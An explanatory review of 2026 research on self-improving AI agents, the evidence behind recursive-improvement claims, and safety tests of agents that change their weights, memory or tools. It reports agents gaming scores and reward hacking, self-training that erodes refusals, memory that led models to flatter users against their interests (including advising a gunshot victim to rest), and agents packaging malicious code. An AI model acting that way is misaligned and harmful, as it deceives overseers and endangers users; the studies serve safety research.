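The archive lets the search continue from a change that initially looks harmful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes to the agents' code. It also worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini worked on the Polyglot tasks.

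| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On Polyglot, the agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search and a smaller but still substantial 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The difference could come from choosing the highest of many noisy scores, or from changes that suited those 50 tasks particularly well.

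The agents' changes were ordinary software improvements. One let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a specific piece of text instead of the whole file. Another made the agent attempt a problem several times and use a model to choose the best solution. Repeated attempts use more computation per problem, so part of the higher score may come from the extra computation rather than from using the same amount better.

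Some of the changes also helped with other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

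Two ablations tested the main parts of the design. In one, the starting agent made every modification, so the improver never changed. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system beat both. The fixed-improver ablation shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but it is not a swap test.

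A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred "significant API costs" (fees for using commercial models). The best agent roughly matched the best independently checked open-source agent, which people had designed, but did worse than the best proprietary agents. Some variants in this line of work raised their score without doing what it was meant to measure.

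### Agents chosen for their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible because both require coding, but an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search with a measure of how well an agent's descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. For example, it could favour an agent that scores 30% and whose children score 50% over one that scores 40% and whose children score 35%.

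The Mendel Gödel Machine compares how two agents from separate branches handled the same problem and uses the differences to suggest code changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search. The finished agent gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, neither of which was used in the search. A comparison agent produced by the Huxley-Gödel method lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so their gains are not directly comparable, but the 42-point gain during the search was a poor predictor of improvement on the other two benchmarks.

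Researchers tested improvement skill more directly with a system called AIDE². They compared two agents as improvers, one discovered by the system and one engineered by people, running each three times from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Automatically discovering an improver that matches a human-engineered one is still useful, but it does not show that the discovery process produces ever better improvers.

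### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its coding agent, but not the procedure that turned test records into instructions for the next change. People had written that procedure specifically for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Meta and several universities, removed the restriction on editing it.

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does work such as reviewing a paper, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. Because the meta agent's own code is part of that program, it can rewrite how it analyses results, keeps records and proposes changes. In the main experiments, the model weights, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

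On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system's score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, where 1 means solving every task. The original Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar gain, from 0.142 to 0.307, but the new system had no procedure designed for coding. Improving without such a procedure matters more in other fields, where skill at the task may have little to do with skill at editing programs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two other tasks. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote a function that scored a simulated four-legged robot's movements, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot to maximize that score. During the search, the goal was to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, it was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median final score over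 five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
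| Full Hyperagents system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its decisions in the required format. If half of the papers had been accepted, an agent that wrote "accept" or "reject" at random would have scored about 0.5. A fairer baseline is the 0.630 scored by an existing reviewing agent designed by people.

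The robot result shows a clearer change in behaviour. Most reward functions written by the full system made the robot jump, while those written by the hand-adapted system often left it standing as tall as it could. A reward function that used only the robot's height as the score achieved 0.348.

The full system was significantly better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine and both ablations, but not significantly better than the version adapted by hand. The results suggest that an agent can do some of the work of adapting an improver to a new field, but they don't establish that it does this better than people.

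According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, once the meta agent had access to its own code, it built a tool to track performance across generations and a memory that combined lessons from different versions. In one entry, it recorded that one version was accurate but too harsh and another was more balanced but less accurate, and it recommended combining their strengths. The system also detected that an agent was accepting 94% of papers and corrected the problem.

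Zhang and colleagues then tested whether such methods helped with an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They took hyperagents developed on paper review and robot rewards, kept the meta agent fixed, and gave it 50 iterations to produce better task agents. The Decoder reports an improvement of 0.630. The original meta agent, working with the original task agent, achieved a median improvement of 0.0.

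The experienced meta agent was transferred with its task agent, so this was not a strict swap test, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count it as one. However, the November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* includes an ablation in which the transferred meta agent, not the transferred task agent, accounts for nearly all of the benefit, so a better improver is the more likely explanation. Some of the difference may still come from repairing the output format, since the original task agent also scored zero on mathematics grading because of its format.

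It is less clear whether the gains build on one another. When the system continued to modify itself on the mathematics task, runs that began with transferred hyperagents had a higher median score than runs that began from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the system edit its rule for choosing parents. The resulting rules performed better than random choice but not better than the human-designed rule.

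### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: changing the evaluator

Hyperagents still aimed for scores they could not alter. Fixed scoring works for coding, where tests can check the result, but nobody has a fixed test for whether a scientific paper is well written. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score.

The system divides its search into periods called epochs. The evaluator stays the same throughout an epoch, so the scores of agents in that epoch are comparable. Between epochs, the system may switch to a different evaluator or change the objective in other ways, for example by introducing harder tasks or rewarding agents for beating an opponent.

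According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the system checks each replacement evaluator against a fixed reference, such as objective answers or human labels. This makes it harder for an evaluator to be adopted just because it is more lenient. But an evaluator that agrees with people on the reference examples may still misjudge new kinds of work, especially if agents produced that work to score well with it.

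On two coding benchmarks, agents developed with changing evaluators outperformed those from the comparison system. The evidence for writing papers and proofs is weaker because the judging panels included graders that the system itself had evolved. With its own grader on the panel, the system's proof writer scored higher than one designed by people. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the apparent advantage disappeared, though matching a human-designed proof writer is still a real result.

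### RSI-Env: gains on some tests, losses on others

A fixed evaluator that covers only one ability can miss losses in others. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured several abilities while an agent worked on itself. The agent could edit its harness, train its own weights or do both. It began with Qwen3.8-27B and a minimal harness that gave the model a command line and a tool for summarising long histories. After each accepted change, the new version took over the research and inherited the files and notes left by earlier versions.

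The agent had up to ten rounds of three hours each. In four of the runs, it received no benchmark scores and had to design its own tests. Its goal in one run was to improve generally, and in the others it was to improve its reasoning, use of tools or knowledge. A separate program accepted each proposed version if it was valid and could run, without checking whether it was better.

Qu and colleagues tested the final versions on 198 science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2026), 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and 500 short factual questions (SimpleQA). They ran every item three times and reported average accuracy, except for the command-line tasks, where they reported the share solved at least once.

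| Goal | Science | Mathematics | Command line | Facts | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% | – |
| General improvement | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% | Harness |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% | Harness and weights |
| Use of tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% | Harness |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% | Harness and weights |

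Of the 16 final scores, eight rose, seven fell and one stayed the same. The general-improvement run gained 8 points on the science questions but lost almost 5 on the factual ones, even though the agent had instructions to avoid making existing abilities worse. The agent might have caught the loss with better tests of its own, but the rule for accepting changes could not have revealed it.

The table reports one run for each goal, so some changes may be due to chance. The rise in mathematics from 53.3% to 56.7% is an average of one more problem solved out of 30. The drop in science from 65.2% to 53.0% in the knowledge run is less likely to be due to chance, because it amounts to about 24 questions out of 198.

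In the knowledge run, a new harness raised accuracy on the factual questions from 82% to 85%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, which raised accuracy to 88%. Both changes helped with the target task, but without a swap test, two equal gains in a row do not show that the second version was better at improving itself.

Access to benchmark scores did not reliably improve the agent's performance. In separate runs with a named benchmark and feedback on it, the agent reached 60.0% in mathematics and 18.0% on the command-line tasks, but fell to 65.6% on the factual questions, more than 16 points below its starting score.

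Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, try to improve the Qwen agent without changing themselves. In the runs without benchmark feedback, 18 of the 32 scores fell, ten rose and four stayed the same. The stronger models were not consistently better at improving the agent, but they stopped after one to seven of the 30 available hours, while the agent that modified itself used 25 to 29. The effect of their skill therefore can't be separated from the effect of the time they spent.

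### A robot whose accepted changes did not add up

The losses in RSI-Env could go unnoticed because acceptance did not depend on performance. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, used much stricter acceptance tests but met a different problem. Coding agents revised the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds, over several weeks of continuous operation, but the robot never succeeded at its main task. It was supposed to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge and move any items already there to other shelves.

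The robot ran a program that used skills such as finding, approaching and grasping an object. The agents could rewrite this program and its skills or install outside models for tasks such as recognising objects. People could repair only the harness, including the tests, the agents' memory and the description of the robot's controls.

Before accepting a change to a skill, the harness replayed the recorded failure to see whether the new code fixed it. It then compared the old and new versions on fresh scenes and on a task that the agent proposing the change had never seen. Changes kept passing these tests. To see how they could do so without helping with the fridge task, suppose that a task has m steps. The chance of completing it is

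S = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds once the robot reaches it. If the robot cannot find the top shelf, one of these factors is zero, so the whole product is zero however much another skill improves. In the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes and failed at grasping in the fourth.

The same formula explains why the agents mostly improved the early steps. The fridge task had about fifteen steps, so if each succeeded 80% of the time, the robot would reach the last one in about 4% of attempts. The agents therefore had few failures of the later skills to learn from and few chances to test a repair. Almost all the accepted changes concerned perception, which comes first in every task.

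The top shelf was difficult because the robot's image models could find shelves but could not reliably tell which one was at the top. The agents tried to make up for this with rules about edges, gaps and positions. The skill for finding regions in the fridge grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. Each of 27 attempted repairs fixed the same recorded scene and failed to fix the other. A version from round 36 passed every test, but the problem returned when the robot began to view the fridge from other positions.

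Wang argues that the system needed a vision-language model, which can interpret a phrase such as "the top shelf" in relation to a whole image. The agents installed such models in the final rounds, but the robot never used them, so they could not improve the system.

Faults in the harness also misled the agents. One test counted an object as within reach if the robot was inside a sphere around it, so the agents' code came to park the robot exactly on the sphere's surface. The memory listed some ideas as failures although nobody had tried them. When people corrected such faults, the agents sometimes progressed quickly. For example, the feedback at first didn't include the fact that the jars were outside the cameras' view, and the agents kept trying to choose better among the visible objects. Once the feedback included this, they requested a model for choosing camera positions, fixed a bug in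 the planner they received and created a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot could search for objects it could not see.

People repaired the harness about twice for every skill change it accepted. Wang concludes that the coding agents were rarely the main obstacle. The search skill's success supports this view, as does the newer model's failure to solve the fridge task. But this was one long experiment without a control group, and the agents' models and settings changed along the way. The experiment identified plausible causes of failure but did not measure how much each contributed.

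*ReSkill* (2026) reports more success with a system that tests each candidate as part of the complete task before adopting it. Across ten robot tasks, average success on the layouts used for development rose from 30.0% to 86.2%. Because these are development scores and the tasks differ from Wang's, the comparison does not prove that testing the whole task made the difference. However, a tool-storage task provides some direct evidence that such tests are necessary, since 24 of the 26 remaining failures had passed the checks on individual steps.

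## What a review of 114 studies found about claims of recursive improvement

Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems in October 2026 to find out how researchers usually support claims of recursive self-improvement. They recorded what each study claimed and which tests it reported. They did not rerun any system or average the gains, because tasks, measures and budgets differ too much between studies.

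### How they found and coded the studies

On 17 October 2026, the reviewers searched the titles and abstracts on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 173 papers, 55 of them from the first 17 days of that month. To qualify, a paper had to describe a working loop that keeps its changes, an experiment on that loop and a claim of improvement. The reviewers excluded surveys, position papers and pure theory, but kept papers on loops that had been run and failed.

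In 90 of the 114 studies, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention the idea only as motivation, and the main figures exclude them. The label is loose. Zhou and colleagues, for example, apply it to any system that modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the updated version for later tasks and further modifications, even if the improver doesn't get better. This may be why only 26 of the 90 studies claim a better improver.

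A language model read each paper, proposed a code for each of 30 items and pointed to the supporting passages. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's codes, and a third reader settled the disagreements without knowing which codes came from the model. Another person independently coded the comparisons between improvers in all 43 works that claimed a better improver or appeared to contain such a comparison.

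### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that the one label can cover:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system is better than the first | An audit of both systems with the same budget | A higher development score |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | An audit at each retained round, on the same tasks | An audit of the final system only |
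| Repeatability | The loop produces gains again when restarted | Audits of at least two independent runs of the full loop | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better systems than an earlier one | A swap test | A run with a changing improver compared with a run with a fixed one |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage itself grows | Swap tests at several stages, with growing differences and the total cost | A few rounds of rising scores |

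To measure repeatability, researchers have to run the whole loop five times and see how much luck affects which agent it finds. This is easy to confuse with carefully testing one evolved agent five times, which only measures how much luck affects that agent's score.

None of the claims implies all the others. A loop can produce gains that accumulate and repeat even if its improver stays fixed. An improver can also get better while scores level off, because the system it works on is near its performance limit. Many useful systems require only a better product, and researchers who claim no more than that need only show that the product improved.

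### How often researchers reported the evidence

The table gives the share of studies that report each kind of test. The second column covers the 29 sampled papers that remained eligible and uses the third reader's final codes. The last column covers 20 established works, including STaR, Reflexion and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Reported test | 90 studies | Sample checked by people | Established works |
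|---|---|---|---|
| Final system tested on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% | 45% |
| Audits across rounds or at scheduled checkpoints | 43% | 45% | 30% |
| Two or more audited runs of the full loop | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| Comparison with a matched budget | 37% | 34% | 20% |

Another 30% of the 90 studies kept their test tasks only partly separate from the development tasks, or did not explain the separation. In 14 of them, the researchers also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which version of the system to report. Nine studies evaluated their systems only on the development tasks.

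Of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains, 27 audited the system along the way, while 14 reported neither such audits nor audited reruns. In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers ran the loop once or did not give the number of runs. Reruns take a lot of computation when each one trains models or carries out many agent tasks, but the result of a single run can be misleading. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, a system that automates part of model training. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and for 19 the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. This would be expected if the loop had picked those candidates partly because of lucky first scores.

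Most studies (87%) compare their system with a baseline, but only 37% give the baseline the same budget as the loop. Without a matched budget, the gain may simply come from extra computation.

The review also recorded whether development gains held up in an audit. For 64 of the 90 studies, this is unknown because the researchers did not report development and audit scores together. In 22 of the other 26, some development gains carried over only partly or not at all. For example, one version of a system called RRSI had the highest development score of any version tested, but on unfamiliar tasks it scored within a point of the unmodified system. These 22 studies do not give a failure rate, because researchers may be more likely to report both scores when they differ, and some of the cases concern a baseline or a discarded variant rather than the proposed system.

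### Comparisons between improvers

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of them. Only four of the 23 ran a swap test with matched budgets. Three more used the same starting system but did not state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator.

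The results of the four swap tests, in STOP, MASS, Sivia and MetaRSI, also differ in strength. STOP's result depended on the language model. In MASS, the later version of the model was better at optimising workflows, but one model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Judges' scores for the system rose, while its results on two benchmarks scored by running code stayed flat. Sivia, which learns to draw, did better with its learned updater than with its initial one when both revised the same skill.

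*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change itself by turning its own runs into verified training data, editing its harness, or training its weights. A scheduler decides the order of these changes, which can matter a great deal. For example, the system might add an instruction to the harness, collect the successful runs that result, train the model on them and then delete the instruction. The model would keep the ability without having to read the instruction every time.

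The scheduler can also rewrite how each of the three procedures diagnoses failures and proposes changes. After a series of changes, another agent revises the scheduling policy. The model being improved fills all these roles, so the gains do not come from a stronger teacher model.

For the swap test, Tan and colleagues ran the original improver on one copy of a released version of the system and the updated improver on an identical copy, with the same budget and the same sealed test data. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. Since the copies were identical, the extra 2.3 points cannot come from a better starting system. MetaRSI is also among the studies with audited reruns and a matched-budget baseline.

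The result covers one update of the improver at one starting point, so it does not show that the next update would add as much. It is also limited to code and to science questions with fixed answers, although Tan and colleagues argue that self-improvement must eventually work where argument, replication or measurement settles what is correct. In their survey of 45 systems, 69% improve against a target that a machine can check. Chen, Zhu and Zheng similarly place 72% of their 90 studies in fields with checkable results.

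### AIDE²: the same test without a clear winner

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system keeps a rewrite if the new agent's solutions score higher on data hidden from that agent.

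In the eight-day main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that the company Weco had developed over two years. The number of acceptances is weak evidence of progress, since about four of 99 useless proposals would be accepted by chance under the simple model of noisy scores described earlier. The system accepted two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

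Tests outside the loop provide better evidence. On four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, the final agent beat the starting agent and matched or exceeded Weco's. However, an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not improve performance everywhere. In a separate test with 38 cases, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, even though the loop had not selected for this. Weco's agent had a rate of 39%, or about three more cases than the final agent.

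These results are evidence of a better product, not a better improver, because Weco's agent did all the rewriting in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether a discovered agent would be a better improver. The system to be improved was the agent accepted at step 47. That agent also served as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, and Weco's agent did so in three others.

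The two groups of runs ended with almost the same average score. The discovered agent approached its final level after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, which could mean that it needs fewer attempts. But the runs varied too much for three of each kind to show whether it does, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say that more runs, followed by tests of every final agent on outside benchmarks, would cost too much. The two averages are also development scores, so even a large difference between them would have needed an audit.

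AIDE² is not one of the 26 studies because Srikanth and colleagues do not claim a better improver. Counting only studies that make this claim therefore leaves out researchers who ran the comparison but did not make the claim. Of all 90 studies, six ran a swap test with matched budgets.

### How far to trust the counts

The language model that did the first coding was not very reliable. Its codes matched the settled ones on 81% of the 900 cells in the human-checked sample. The third reader decided 174 of the 177 disagreements between the model and the human coder in the human's favour. Before those decisions, Chen, Zhu and Zheng had already used the disagreements to clarify their rules and recode the affected items for every study, again with the model's help. No person checked the individual codes of the 85 studies outside the sample, except for the comparisons between improvers.

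The errors tend to favor the studies. Studies outside the sample were coded more often as using truly separate test tasks, and less often as promising more than they test, than studies in the sample. The figure of 60% is therefore probably too high. The finding that reruns are scarce is more reliable. In the sample, ten studies tested on unused tasks without auditing reruns, and only two audited reruns without testing on unused tasks.

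The search by label also missed relevant work. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents entered the review only through the comparison set of established works. LM2LM, whose comparison with its untrained model amounts to a swap test, is not among the 114 studies. The established works show a similar pattern: of the eight that claim a better improver, one (STOP) includes a swap test. But these works are a selected list, so they cannot show what is typical of work that does not use the label.

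The codes describe what researchers published. A team may have rerun its loop five times and mentioned only one run, so an unreported control doesn't mean the study failed it. The counts also include reported controls whether or not the study passed them.

### Comparison with other surveys

Wu, Xu and colleagues based their conclusions in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (September 2026) on reported results instead of a count of test designs. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and "in limited settings" become better at producing further ones. They do not think existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

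The two verdicts are consistent. MetaRSI is the sort of limited setting that Wu and colleagues describe, and the count of four in 26 shows how few researchers have tested such claims properly. But this agreement is not independent confirmation, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng adapted their criteria partly from Wu and colleagues, who had already proposed the swap test under another name, and took the 20 established works from the same survey.

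Two other surveys reach similar conclusions. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, *AI4AI Survey* (2026), a synthesis of hundreds of studies, concludes that evidence of lasting and compounding improvement remains limited. In July, Chen, Wang and Qu called measurement rigorous enough for governance the field's "most underpopulated niche". They searched titles and abstracts by keyword, which can show what a system changes but rarely whether its developers also used the test tasks to choose a version. Chen, Zhu and Zheng could check for that in the full text and appendices. But they did not count tests for compounding, so the case against accelerating improvement still depends on the surveys' interpretation of the literature.

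## Safety tests before and after self-improvement

An agent that gets better at its tasks may also become more willing to carry out harmful requests, and testing it only on those tasks would not reveal this. Shao and colleagues looked for such side effects, which they call "misevolution", in agents that had changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In most of their experiments, nobody attacked the agent or gave it harmful material to learn from.

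### Weights: models trained on their own tasks

For the first route, Shao and colleagues tested self-trained models released by other researchers, along with the original versions of those models. Four of the self-trained models came from Absolute Zero, in which a model sets and solves its own coding tasks. Each model received plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals, and a classifier or another language model judged the response. The first three columns give the percentage of safe responses before and after self-training. The last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

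| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

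All 14 scores fell. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

However, these models had little safety training to lose. Their developer had not yet fine-tuned them as assistants, which is why they gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests from the start. A model that follows instructions badly can also look safe because its answers are useless. Training that makes it more competent will then lower its safety score without making it more willing to do harm. This could account for some of the smaller drops. It does not explain the last column as well, because the judge counted only clear refusals, not irrelevant or broken code. In that column, the smaller coding model went from 50 refusals to one.

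Two other systems started from models that had already received more training. AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks for an agent to learn from, began with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, and it also became less safe. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. The share of 140 test cases in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, as judged by fixed rules rather than by a model. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHAs, although each category contains only a handful of cases.

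Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, using harmless training data that people had chosen. To show that self-generated data is worse, researchers would have to train a second copy of each starting model for equally long on human-written problems and give both copies the same safety tests. Shao and colleagues only compare models before and after self-training. Their results are good evidence that self-training can reduce safety, but they don't show whether it does so more than other training.

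Absolute Zero had reported a different warning sign. While working on a task, its version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. One such passage is weak evidence of how the model would behave, and the tests in the table did not include this model.

### Memory: lessons from harmless work

The clearest loss of safety training occurred in SE-Agent, a coding agent whose model weights never changed. Using Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct, it worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then added those strategies to its prompt and gave it the 160 requests for malicious code. The model had refused 159 of them (99.4%) without the strategies, but refused only 87 (54.4%) with them. Successful attacks rose from one to 33, and the remaining 40 requests produced incomplete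 or useless code.

The prompt with the memory was much longer than the one without it, and it included a statement that the model could learn from earlier successful tasks and use them to complete the current one. Either difference might have weakened the refusals, whatever the lessons contained.

A second experiment tested for harm to the people an agent is supposed to serve. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a record of three successful and three failed past actions, followed by a new request. In one case, the record showed that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy only 2% of the time. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, the agent issued a refund. In a medical case, past advice to go to hospital had received angry reviews, and an agent running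 on Gemini-2.5-Pro told a person with a gunshot wound to rest and breathe deeply.

With a memory, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro, repeated actions that had earned approval in more than 60% of the cases, even though doing so went against the interests of the user or the business. Without a memory, no model did this in any case. Of the seven models, GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini-2.5-Pro the highest. However, Claude-4-Sonnet recommended the emergency room for a gunshot wound, explaining that the danger outweighed the poor ratings.

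These cases measure how models respond to a badly biased record, not how often an agent would accumulate one. The instructions also pushed models in the same direction by defining success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. In a live version, an agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds and built its own memory. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable until round 60, then deteriorated suddenly, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A single episode can therefore be enough to cause a decline, which makes occasional checks less reassuring than they would be if the decline were gradual. But this was one run, and under one of the published prompts, the simulated customer gives high scores only to a salesperson who lies about the product, which real customers would rarely do.

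### Is it the content of the memory?

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a control that the SE-Agent experiment lacked. (This group did not develop Absolute Zero.) The agents stored experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and the harness added the three most relevant entries to the prompt for each new task. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks.

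When agents used a memory collected in advance, harmful completions increased in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three benchmarks). On BrowserART, a test of web agents, the rise was between 6 and 14 percentage points. Claude-4.5-Sonnet went from 17% to 23% and GPT-4o from 37% to 50%. On the web tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, the rise was 2 to 7 points. Agents that kept adding to their memory during use deteriorated early and did not recover, and some runs continued to get worse beyond 800 steps.

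For the control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra detail in the system instructions, so that the prompt stayed equally long. The part of the table for BrowserART shows the result:

| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
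| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had almost no effect, and the household tests gave similar results. This makes it more likely that the strategies themselves weakened SE-Agent's refusals. The control does not rule out an effect from the other difference between SE-Agent's prompts, the advice to use past successes.

GPT-4o became less safe as the harness retrieved more entries from completed tasks, although each entry was harmless. This is probably because the entries describe ways to proceed, such as opening a container and placing something inside, but not when to stop.

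Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which experience had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the outcome changed because the agent had mainly learned from experience to write its commands in the right format. Before that, it had been safe only because it could not carry out the task. On BrowserART, this was the cause in at most 17% of the cases for any model.

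Agents in real use will also receive harmful requests and remember how they responded. When GPT-4o's memory included refusals of harmful tasks, its harmful behaviour rose much less, even if the memory also contained harmful tasks it had completed. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

### Tools and workflows

The tool experiments by Shao and colleagues show less about self-improvement because they have no before-and-after comparison. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, an agent was first given a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task where a security flaw in that tool could matter. Across eight models, the outcome was unsafe in an average of 65.5% of cases, from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool was faulty in slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool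 without a necessary check.

A flaw in a saved tool affects every later task that uses it, though an agent that wrote new code for each task might have made the same mistakes. An agent can also use a saved tool on data it doesn't suit. In one example, an agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the program on medical records, where age and postcode remained and could still identify patients.

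The researchers also tested whether agents would adopt malicious tools from the internet. They hid harmful code in copies of eight popular software projects, which gave 371 samples, and asked agents to package each one as a tool. The instructions told the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the samples and the worst refused 0.27%. When the prompt asked for a safety assessment first, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Most of the failure therefore came from not asking the agents to check, although these two models still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects when asked.

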